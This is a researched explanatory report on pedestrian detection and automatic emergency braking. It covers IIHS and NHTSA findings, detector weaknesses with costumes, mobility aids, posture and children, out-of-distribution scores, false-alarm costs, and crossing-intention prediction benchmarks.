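NHTSA's rule cites an estimate, based on police reports, that pedestrian AEB prevents about a quarter of pedestrian crashes. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, studied car models on which the system was optional, so that cars with and without it were otherwise similar. She compared their rates of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year, then compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a type that AEB could not affect. The second comparison helps correct for the possibility that people who pay extra for a safety feature drive less, or more carefully.

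IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that, overall, cars with AEB had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and 30 per cent fewer that caused injury. At night on roads without streetlights, there was no difference in risk.

The reduction was 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent at night on well-lit roads, Streetsblog USA reported. These similar figures suggest that AEB works less well on dark roads because of the lack of light rather than other features of night driving, such as tired or drunk pedestrians. But the study also found no reduction on roads with speed limits above 50 mph. Unlit roads are often fast, so speed may explain some of the apparent effect of darkness. Unlit night-time crashes are also only part of the data, so the study could have missed a small benefit in the dark.

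The average of 27 per cent probably overstates how well these cars prevented deaths. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), and the study found no benefit in these conditions. According to Kidd and Spivey, nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark, with or without street lighting.

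### Night-time ratings since 2022

Cicchino's study covers cars already on the road by 2022, and manufacturers have had strong reasons to improve since. IIHS introduced its night-time test in August 2022. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned a superior rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

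In that test, a mannequin either crossed the car's path, with the car traveling at 12 or 25 mph, or walked along the road, with the car traveling at 25 or 37 mph. IIHS scored the average speed reduction over five runs. Automotive Fleet reported that only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided every collision on both low and high beams.

IIHS now combines day and night tests in one pedestrian rating and requires a minimum rating for its annual safety awards. According to Equipment World's *The Safest Pickup Trucks of 2026*, a car needs a standard system rated at least "acceptable" to earn Top Safety Pick, and a "good" rating to earn the higher Top Safety Pick+. WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* lists 45 winners of the higher award, including the Forester, so at least 45 models on sale in 2026 have a good rating in a test that includes darkness.

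The redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 also has a good pedestrian rating, according to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards*. IIHS had not rated the 2025 model in the same test, so the two can't be compared directly. The CR-V is missing from WTKR's list, but its pedestrian rating can't be inferred from that, because the awards also depend on headlights and on how well the car protects its occupants.

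AAA found a similar trend. Its *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that the cars it tested avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions in 2025 and none in 2019. Carrier Management (2025) says the 2025 tests took place on a closed course, where a robotic adult crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph. The improvement is large, but the cars still hit the target in two out of five runs, at a modest speed on a track with a single pedestrian and no other activity.

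Larger vehicles do worse. IIHS rated cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups for the first time in 2026. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War* lists two vans rated poor for pedestrians and four vans and pickups rated marginal. Two electric vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, did best.

These ratings do not show whether the newer cars would recognise someone in reflective strips. As of January 2025, the mannequins in the standard IIHS test still wore black and blue. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations add other outfits, including some that change the mannequin's apparent shape.

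### The federal rule and its deadline

IIHS petitioned regulators in March 2022 to require AEB that detects pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA's AEB rule of May 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), requires pedestrian detection in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, figures that include collisions between vehicles.

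Carmakers objected at once through their main American trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and denied the other requests. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

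The Alliance says the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Its example is the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead from speeds of up to 62 mph, which does not involve pedestrians at night.

NHTSA cites low light among its reasons for proposing to delay the deadline to 2031. But it gives no pass rates for the 2025 models that struggled in its preliminary tests, so it is hard to tell how far short the cars fell or how much of the shortfall involved pedestrians. Land Line quotes NHTSA's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles as compliant, which would bar them from sale.

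Different scoring partly explains why NHTSA was pessimistic while many cars earned good IIHS ratings. The federal standard requires the car to avoid touching the mannequin, whereas IIHS's 2022 night test gave partial credit for slowing down. A car that braked late and hit the mannequin at walking pace would fail the federal test but could score well in the IIHS one.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. It complained that the government is meanwhile hurrying to deploy autonomous vehicles, which themselves depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after the proposal's publication and has asked for data on unnecessary braking. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

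## Why are people with an unusual appearance harder to recognise?

Reflective strips can confuse a detector at night, but an unusual outline can do so in full daylight too. Even when a camera records a sharp image of someone in a dinosaur costume, the network can have difficulty fitting it into one of the categories it learned in training.

### How a fixed list of categories produces confident mistakes

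The last layer of a classifier outputs one number, called a logit, for each category on its list. A higher logit means that the image has more of the features that went with that category in training. Many classifiers turn the logits into scores with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit for category i and the sum runs over all the categories. The scores always add up to 1.

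A hypothetical classifier has four categories: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and other object. A woman crosses the road with a large hoop over her shoulder, and the network outputs logits of 2 for pedestrian, 5 for cyclist, 1 for vehicle and 0 for other object. Softmax converts these to scores of 93 per cent for cyclist and less than 5 per cent for pedestrian.

Suppose she also wears a costume that lowers every logit by 4, to −2, 1, −3 and −4. The image fits all four categories much worse than before, but the score for "cyclist" is still 93 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A high score means that one category fits better than the others on the list, but it may still fit badly.

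Training does little to correct this. Every labelled object in the training images belongs to a listed category, and the loss function rewards a score close to 1 for that category, so the network seldom or never gets an example for which the right output is a low score in every category. Adding "other object" to the list helps only partly, because the network learns that category from particular bins, cones and barriers, and a woman with a hoop may not look like any of them.

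Many detectors instead score each category independently, from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar person can then score low in every category, and the system discards the box. So an unusual appearance can lead to a wrong label or to no detection.

Mislabelling a pedestrian is usually a less serious error than missing one. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* that it is better for a car to detect a child and label them as an adult than to miss them. They treat labelling a child as a car as a worse mistake than labelling them as an adult, which seems right, because the label affects how the system expects the child to move.

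### Halloween at Google and Waymo

Developers knew about this problem by October 2015, when Google's self-driving car project invited employees to bring their children, in Halloween costumes, to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015), the software then put every object into one of four categories: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other. Exposure to the costumes was meant to help it recognise, from movement and basic shape, that a child in a tall pointed hat was a child and not a go-kart with a cone-shaped antenna.

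Korosec (2015) reported in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that the cars were parked while the children stood around them. The session therefore gave the engineers sensor recordings of unusual outlines but did not test how a moving car would respond to one.

By 2019 the project had become Waymo, and its Halloween blog post described people in inflatable dinosaur costumes dancing on a street corner. Waymo wrote that in such a case its system recognises that something strange is happening and the car proceeds more cautiously. Unlike the 2015 approach, this one lets the car slow down without correctly labelling the dinosaurs.

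Both accounts describe company practice, but neither Google nor Waymo said how many costumed people the software detected, how many it mislabelled, or how often a car slowed for something harmless.

### Wheelchairs and pushchairs

Benchmarks can hide poor performance on unusual pedestrians because they often put all pedestrians into one category. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. If wheelchair users made up 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians in a test, missing all of them would add at most half a percentage point to a detector's overall miss rate.

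The nuScenes benchmark combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers, most of them adults, into one "pedestrian" class. It leaves out pushchairs, although its annotators labelled them. Ma and colleagues used all the annotated classes instead. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. A 2026 detector that uses lidar and cameras averaged 79.8 on the common classes and 9.2 on the rare ones.

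Another dataset, Argoverse 2, has separate classes for several kinds of unusual road user. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives the average precision of various lidar detectors on it. Of the three below, CenterPoint is the oldest, and VDM-OD is the detector the paper introduces.

| Class | CenterPoint | LION | VDM-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 46.5 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
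| Wheeled device, such as an e-scooter | 10.9 | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| Pushchair | 0.5 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Dog | 3.9 | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| Wheelchair | 0.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Newer detectors have improved greatly on pushchairs but much less on wheelchairs. *Argoverse 2* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports poor results on these classes "despite significant amounts of training data", so a shortage of examples may not fully explain the difficulty. Small objects also return few laser points. Ma and colleagues write that lidar data is too sparse even for people to recognise a pushchair in it. They got better results on rare classes by combining labels from a separate camera detector with positions from lidar.

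Average precision requires the detector to locate an object and label it correctly, so a score of 7.8 does not mean that it fails to notice 92 per cent of wheelchair users. If the detector draws a good box around a wheelchair user but labels it "pedestrian", the benchmark counts a miss for "wheelchair", though the car would probably still stop. The table does not separate labelling errors from failures to detect the person.

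Training on specific kinds of pedestrian can greatly help detectors tell them apart. Liu and colleagues filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, labelled about 28,000 images, and trained seven detectors on nine categories of pedestrian. Counting a box as correct if it overlapped the annotator's box by at least half, one detector, YOLOX, reached an average precision of 88.9 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, but 16.2 for people with canes. A cane is thin, and the detectors often labelled its user as an ordinary pedestrian. This mistake matters only if the system would have given the person more time to cross.

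The wheelchair result is probably optimistic. The camera was on a four-metre pole in a car park, not on a car. The people in the images were graduate students, not real users of mobility aids, and they shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, all filmed on one day. The chairs in the test images therefore probably also appeared in the training images.

### Standing with legs together

Posture alone can make a person harder to detect. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues tested eight camera-based detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall, and annotators had marked 17 joints on each. Five detectors were specialised for pedestrians, and three were versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector, one of them trained further on pedestrians.

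The researchers used the joints to sort people by posture. They counted a person's legs as together if neither knee was bent more than 12 degrees and the legs were close to parallel, which usually means the person is standing still. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 per cent of all pedestrians on average, ranging from about 6 per cent for Cascade R-CNN to 42 per cent for MGAN. The differences between groups, averaged over the eight detectors, were as follows.

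| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90 degrees or more | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
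| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | The same joint visible | 4.7 |

Every detector had a higher miss rate for people with their legs together, at every threshold. Distance does not seem to explain the differences, because they all stayed in the same direction when the researchers repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall.

Higher thresholds widened some of the gaps. The larger general version of YOLOv12 missed 5.5 per cent of pedestrians when the researchers kept every box and 51 per cent when they discarded boxes that scored below 0.75. The gap in miss rate between people with legs together and everyone else grew from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore increase the miss rate more for people who are standing still than for people who are walking.

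Rarity is a poor explanation for some of these results. About three-quarters of the people in the test images had fairly straight arms, but the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Side views were slightly more common than back views but were harder to detect. The detectors were trained on other datasets, however, which may have had a different mix. A narrow, straight figure may instead be harder to detect because it has fewer distinctive features and looks more like a post, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test this.

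People often bend their elbows when holding a phone, carrying something or pushing a cart, so ordinary carried objects do not seem to make them harder to detect. A mattress or a long, stiff costume that covers the hips and legs plausibly could, because hidden lower joints had the biggest effect in the study. However, most of the hidden joints in the images were probably behind cars, other people or the person's own body.

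The postures that detectors handle worst matter for safety because someone crossing the road ahead usually appears from the side, and someone waiting at the kerb often stands with legs together. A waiting person also keeps the same posture from frame to frame, so a detector that misses them in one frame is likely to miss them in the next.

### Children, skin tone and gender

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested whether detectors miss some demographic groups more than others. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images and labelled gender and age by hand. The skin-tone labels came from one American dataset, because the European ones contained very few dark-skinned people. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision, and older accounts may give different numbers because the figures have changed between versions.

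| Group | Number labelled | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% |
| Light skin | 2,724 | 30.15% |
| Dark skin | 789 | 29.71% |
| Male | 8,805 | 20.32% |
| Female | 7,265 | 21.52% |

All eight detectors missed a much larger share of children than of adults, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap was proportionally largest for the best detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5 per cent of adults but 27 per cent of children, whereas PRNet, the worst at detecting adults, missed 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. Better detection of adults evidently does not carry over fully to children.

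Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller. They found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes, which is consistent with that explanation. But they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so a shortage of children in the training images or differences in proportions and movement could also explain the results.

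For skin tone, the average gap was less than half a percentage point and not significant. Three of the detectors had a significant gap of two to four points, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2.8 per cent lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. The direction of any gap therefore seems to depend on the detector and the data.

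The detectors missed women and men about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, a small but significant difference. Li and colleagues do not establish why, but clothing, height and the places where the images were taken could all contribute.

Both this study and the one on posture tested research detectors on single camera images, without lidar or tracking, so their miss rates are not the share of people a robotaxi would fail to notice. Their measure of fairness also leaves out false alarms, because these involve no real person whose age or skin tone could be recorded. The comparisons between groups are more informative than the absolute rates, though the differences might be smaller or larger in a complete system.

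### Measuring how unfamiliar something is

No list of categories can include every costume, vehicle and carried object. Developers can search recordings for rare examples to train on, but some will always be missing. A system could still be useful with an unfamiliar object if it detected that the object was unfamiliar and responded cautiously.

An out-of-distribution score is a number meant to be high for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest version is 1 minus the highest softmax score. It fails for the woman with the hoop, since it gives 0.07 with or without the costume. Another version, called the energy score, uses the logits directly:

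energy = −ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

The costume raises her energy from −5.1 to −1.1 because it lowers all the logits. The energy score reflects the poor fit, which the softmax probabilities do not show.

This advantage does not reliably hold in practice. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes with a 128-beam lidar and six cameras, in clear and cloudy weather, rain, snow and darkness. Some scenes contained objects such as cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and backpacks. The researchers trained several networks without these objects, then gave every lidar point an out-of-distribution score.

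They report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown point scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The false-alarm measure is the share of known points that the system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown ones.

| Network | Score | AUROC | Known points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | Based on internal features | 91.7% | 32.7% |
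| P3Former | Rejected by all categories | 89.8% | 45.9% |
| P3Former | Energy | 37.9% | 99.8% |
| P3Former | Softmax | 26.4% | 99.5% |
| Mask4Former3D | Energy | 70.8% | 98.2% |
| Mask4Former3D | Softmax | 79.4% | 98.7% |

P3Former's softmax score had an AUROC of 26 per cent, which is much worse than guessing. It means the network was usually more confident in its label for an unknown point than for a known one. This is the confident mistake described earlier, measured on real roads. The energy score did slightly better than softmax on P3Former and worse on Mask4Former3D, and no score of this kind was best on every network.

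Even LIDO, the best method overall, would raise far too many false alarms. The test scans contain an average of about 300 unknown points each. In a scan of 100,000 points, LIDO would catch about 290 of these and wrongly flag more than 32,000 others. Adding cameras did not consistently help. It made Mask4Former3D better at naming known objects in familiar scenes but lowered its AUROC with all five scores tested.

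Results on photographs look much better. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists methods tested on RoadAnomaly, a set of images of unusual objects on roads. The best one, OodDINO, flags only 2.1 per cent of ordinary pixels while catching 95 per cent of unusual ones. But the set has only 60 images, and researchers chose them because they contained something unusual, so it is a weak guide to how often the method would raise false alarms on ordinary stretches of road. Even at 2.1 per cent, the method would wrongly flag about 40,000 pixels in a two-megapixel image of ordinary road.

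One way to reduce false alarms is to look only where an obstacle would matter. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that outlines the road in the camera image and looks inside the outline for patches that the network does not recognise as road. Each patch is a possible obstacle, and a further step checks what it shows. The method ignores an odd sculpture in a front garden, but it could also ignore a costumed child on the pavement who is about to step into the road.

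None of the objects in *DriveOSS* are people, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure how well a system would flag someone in costume. A person in costume may still have visible legs or move like a human, which would make them easier to label correctly. The same familiar features could also keep the out-of-distribution score low when the label is wrong.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

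A car can also detect that something solid is in the way without classifying it. With lidar, the classical method is clustering. The software estimates the road surface, removes the points that lie on it, and groups the remaining points that are close together. If a group is tall enough and lies in or near the car's path, the software reports an obstacle. A person in a dinosaur costume forms a cluster as readily as anyone else, perhaps more readily because the costume is large.

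An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each contains something. Each new scan updates the estimate. In the usual form, the software multiplies the odds that a cell is occupied by a factor that depends on the evidence:

new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of occupancy that the new reading alone would suggest. Suppose a cell starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1, and a laser return from it suggests 70 per cent. One return raises the odds to 2.3, and three returns in successive scans raise them to 12.7, a probability of 93 per cent. A pulse that passes through the cell and hits something behind it lowers the odds instead. Newer systems train networks to estimate occupancy, often from cameras alone, and those networks can again do badly with shapes unlike their training data.

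Both methods can detect a wheelchair without classifying it, but they make other mistakes. Exhaust, spray and steam can return enough light to look solid. A poor estimate of the road surface can make a steep rise look like a wall or remove a low object along with the ground. Clustering may merge a child with the parked car beside her, so that the system reports only one stationary obstacle. The grid formula also treats successive readings as independent, so an error that repeats in every scan is soon treated as nearly certain.

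The larger difficulty is predicting what an unidentified obstacle will do. Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg in time to stop, but predicted no movement while it labelled her "other". A system can do better by tracking an object's movement whatever its label, or by assuming that any unidentified object might start to move. The second approach would make the car slow for every bin and signpost that the detector failed to recognise, because an object 1.5 metres from the lane could enter it in 0.75 seconds at 2 metres per second.

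### What false alarms cost

A system that reacts to anything unfamiliar will raise more false alarms, and even a small error rate soon produces many errors when a car checks the road many times a second.

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per million frames and runs at 10 frames a second. Each car would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would have about 360 a day. If a real obstacle that the system could not identify required emergency braking once in every 10,000 hours, the fleet would meet one such obstacle a day. Even if the system caught every one, more than 99 per cent of its emergency stops would be caused by false alarms.

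These numbers are invented, but they show why developers can't solve the problem just by choosing a cautious threshold. If they accepted ten times as many false alarms to catch a few more real obstacles, each car would brake for nothing about every three hours.

Waiting for confirmation helps with brief errors. A system that needs an alarm in three successive frames will ignore a single bad reading, though a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 metres during the two extra frames. The system will still react to a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam, which stays in view for much longer than three frames. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was an extreme version of this remedy.

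Unnecessary braking is a documented problem in ordinary cars and trucks. Besides the Freightliner investigation, NHTSA opened one in February 2022 into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after 354 complaints that they braked unexpectedly while driver assistance was on. The complaints show that the problem reached customers, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, since many drivers never file one and some may misjudge what happened. A car that brakes hard on a clear road risks being hit from behind. After this braking happens a few times, a driver may switch the system off, which also removes its protection for pedestrians.

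A car can slow gently instead of braking hard when it detects something it can't name. Easing off from 25 mph to 15 mph cuts its stopping distance from 14.5 metres to about 6.6, assuming the same half-second response and firm braking as before. A mistaken slowdown delays the car by a few seconds and perhaps annoys drivers behind, so the system can use a low threshold for slowing gently and a much higher one for an emergency stop. Waymo's description of driving more cautiously near the dancing dinosaurs fits this pattern, although the company did not publish the thresholds or say how often its cars slow down without good reason.

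## Why is it hard to predict who will step into the road?

Even after a driving system has correctly identified a man at the kerb as a pedestrian, it has to predict whether he will step out. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 2.1 seconds to stop, including half a second to respond. In that time a man walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 2.5 metres, most of the width of a traffic lane. He can also start, stop or turn within about a step, which a car can't do.

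### What a predictor works from

The simplest forecast extends a person's recent motion in a straight line. It works for most people most of the time, because people usually carry on with what they are doing. But it is no use to the planner when someone is waiting at the kerb, because that person has no recent motion to extend.

Predictors therefore use other cues as well. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a typical predictor as combining the pedestrian's tracked path and body pose with the vehicle's own movement. Head and body orientation can show whether someone is facing the road or watching the traffic. A map adds the positions of kerbs and crosswalks. Other road users also matter, because people look for gaps between cars and follow their companions.

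Most of these cues are ambiguous. A man who looks towards the car may be about to cross, or he may be waiting for it to pass. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues found that people accepted shorter gaps in traffic after letting more gaps go by, which suggests impatience. Yet those who had waited longest accepted slightly longer gaps, probably because cautious people wait longer. A predictor that learned only to associate long waits with risky crossings would make wrong predictions about these people.

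Extra information can make a forecast worse. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) gave a network two new inputs, the time to collision with nearby vehicles and the location of crossing areas. When they simply added these to the pedestrian's positions, the average error at the end of the forecast rose from 0.55 to 3.73 metres. With a different network, which processed the new inputs separately before combining them, the error was 0.55 metres again.

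Many predictors output several possible paths because a single path can be badly misleading. Suppose half the people who approach a kerb in a certain way stop there and half walk on. Two seconds after reaching the kerb, the walkers are 2.4 metres into the road. A network trained to predict one path with the least squared error will tend to forecast the average, 1.2 metres into the road, where nobody is. Two paths, each with a probability of 50 per cent, describe the situation much better.

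Estimating the probabilities of a pedestrian's possible paths helps only if the planner uses them. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that practical systems usually plan with only one prediction per road user. If that prediction is the most likely path, the planner ignores an unlikely step into the road.

### Why the same cue means less mid-block

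How much a cue should change a forecast depends on how common crossing was to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the cue is among people about to cross than among everyone else. Suppose the ratio is 20 for turning to face the road and leaning forward. All numbers in this example are invented.

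At a marked crossing, 5 per cent of the people near the kerb are about to step out, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The cue multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 19, or a probability of 51 per cent. Mid-block, only 0.1 per cent are about to step out, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The same cue raises them to 20 to 999, or a probability of 2 per cent.

Both forecasts are correct. Of 50 people who turn and lean like this mid-block, about 49 will stay on the pavement. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the mid-block figure to 29 per cent, and a third would raise it to 89 per cent. But cues are seldom independent, since someone who faces the road usually looks at the traffic too. Waiting for more cues also leaves the car less distance in which to stop.

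A predictor can make the problem worse by starting with too low a probability that a person will cross. If that probability starts at zero, no cue can raise it. The software in Tempe came close to this because it did not consider crossing the road as a possible goal for people away from crosswalks.

### What a 2 per cent chance is worth

A planner should compare the harm it might prevent with the cost of acting. It should slow down when

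p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that the person steps out, r is how much slowing now reduces the chance of hitting them if they do, H is the harm of a collision and C is the cost of slowing down.

Suppose that if a pedestrian steps out, having eased off reduces the chance of a collision by only 5 percentage points, because the car could usually brake in time anyway, and that the developers count a collision as 10,000 times worse than the delay. If the chance of stepping out is 2 per cent, the expected benefit of slowing is 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 times the harm of the delay, so the car should slow. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the benefit is half the harm of the delay, so the car should keep its speed.

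The cue therefore changes what the car should do, even though the man will probably stay put in either case. A planner that uses only the most likely path would treat the two cases alike. If braking hard is 100 times as bad as easing off, a 2 per cent chance that he steps out doesn't justify it unless braking hard prevents far more collisions than easing off does.

Developers have to choose the value of H, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The calculation also depends on the predictor distinguishing a 2 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, which is hard for a network trained on a few thousand people.

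### JAAD and PIE

Most published research on crossing prediction uses two datasets from the same research group. Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) has 346 short clips from cameras in cars. Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) has six hours of footage, all filmed in Toronto in clear weather, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). PIE has no night-time clips and JAAD has three.

In the JAAD dataset, annotators drew boxes around the pedestrians and recorded whether they crossed in front of the car. For many pedestrians, they also recorded whether the person was walking or standing and looking or not looking, and noted gestures, age and gender. *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports that only 686 of the 2,786 pedestrians have these behavioural labels.

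The PIE dataset records pedestrians' intentions separately from their actions. Volunteers watched the clips and judged whether each person wanted to cross. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) points out that these judgements are estimates, since nobody can observe an intention directly. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page lists 519 people who intended to cross and did, 894 who intended to cross but didn't, and 429 who didn't intend to cross.

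Of the people who seemed to want to cross, 63 per cent did not cross in front of the car. Many were presumably waiting for traffic or a signal. Knowing that someone wants to cross is therefore not enough to predict that they will step out now.

*PIE* (Rasouli et al., 2019) reported 79 per cent accuracy at estimating whether pedestrians intended to cross. About 77 per cent of the people in the dataset intended to cross, so a model that always answered "yes" would score nearly as well if the test set had the same mix.

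For crossing itself, the imbalance is usually reversed. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) gives these counts. Its figures for PIE differ slightly from York's. JAAD-behaviour is the part of JAAD that focuses on people at or near the point of crossing.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Crossed | Score for always answering "no" |
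|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-behaviour | 648 | 402 | 38% |
| JAAD-all | 2,580 | 490 | 81% |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 72% |

An accuracy of 80 per cent can thus be worthless on one dataset and respectable on another. Most crossings in the data are also ordinary. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026), which describes a tool for generating synthetic examples, says that jaywalking, sudden dashes and pauses in the middle of the road are severely under-represented.

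Even so, people in these datasets cross far more often than people on an ordinary stretch of pavement. Gesnouin and colleagues also weighted the two outcomes during training to make up for the imbalance. This common practice teaches a network to behave roughly as if half of all pedestrians crossed. If such a network gives a well-calibrated score of 95 per cent, the evidence favours crossing by 19 to 1. On a street where only 0.1 per cent of pedestrians cross, the actual probability of crossing is then about 1.9 per cent. Developers can correct the score only if they know the local crossing rate, which varies by street and hour.

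The usual test gives the predictor half a second of observation, ending one to two seconds before the person starts to cross (*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*, 2026). A car at 25 mph travels 11 to 22 metres in those one to two seconds. It needs 14.5 metres to stop, so whether it can stop in time may depend on whether the warning comes closer to one second ahead or two.

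### Tests of vision-language models

Specialised predictors now score highly on both datasets. One model published in 2026 reached 89 per cent accuracy on JAAD and 93 per cent on PIE, as cited in *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026). Other researchers use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models have general knowledge of streets and people that a network trained only on crossing clips lacks.

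Information about the car seems to matter a good deal when vision-language models predict a pedestrian's intentions. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) added the vehicle's speed, its changes over time and instructions about timing to the prompt. Accuracy improved by up to 19.8 per cent, and automatically refined prompts added a further 12.5 per cent. The paper reports that the models outperformed conventional vision-based predictors.

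Takken and You tested two general-purpose models on 115 clips filmed at night in six cities, and showed the same clips to five people with driving licences. Each clip showed the two seconds before a pedestrian either started to cross or did not. Only 32 of the clips led up to a crossing.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of crossings predicted | Share of "crossing" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
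| People (average) | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 53% | 35% |
| Always "no" | 72% | 0% | None given |

ChatGPT was somewhat more accurate than a rule that never predicts a crossing, but it missed 11 of the 32 crossings. Gemini was less accurate than the rule. The human result shows that the clips contained usable information that neither model fully extracted.

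This was a small student project, and the figures for single cities are very unstable. ChatGPT's score of 100 per cent in Tokyo, for example, was based on only four people who crossed. The clips ran up to the moment of crossing, so the predictions came with less warning than the usual test requires. Neither model was built to control a car. We can conclude little from the experiment about a vision-language model trained on driving data, but it is a reason to doubt that general knowledge alone solves the problem.

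### How a good average can hide a sudden crossing

Researchers who forecast whole paths measure how far the forecast is from where the person went. If dₜ is the distance between the two positions at step t, and there are n steps, then for one person

average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

final displacement error = dₙ

They then average each figure over everyone in the test. These averages are easy to compare, but ordinary walking dominates them.

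Suppose 98 of 100 pedestrians stay on the pavement and two unexpectedly step into the road. One predictor is off by 0.2 metres for each of the 98 and by 3 metres for the other two, roughly the error from predicting that someone will stand still when they walk into the road for two and a half seconds. Its mean error in final position is 0.26 metres. A second predictor is off by 0.3 metres for everyone, so its average is worse, but only it predicted the two crossings.

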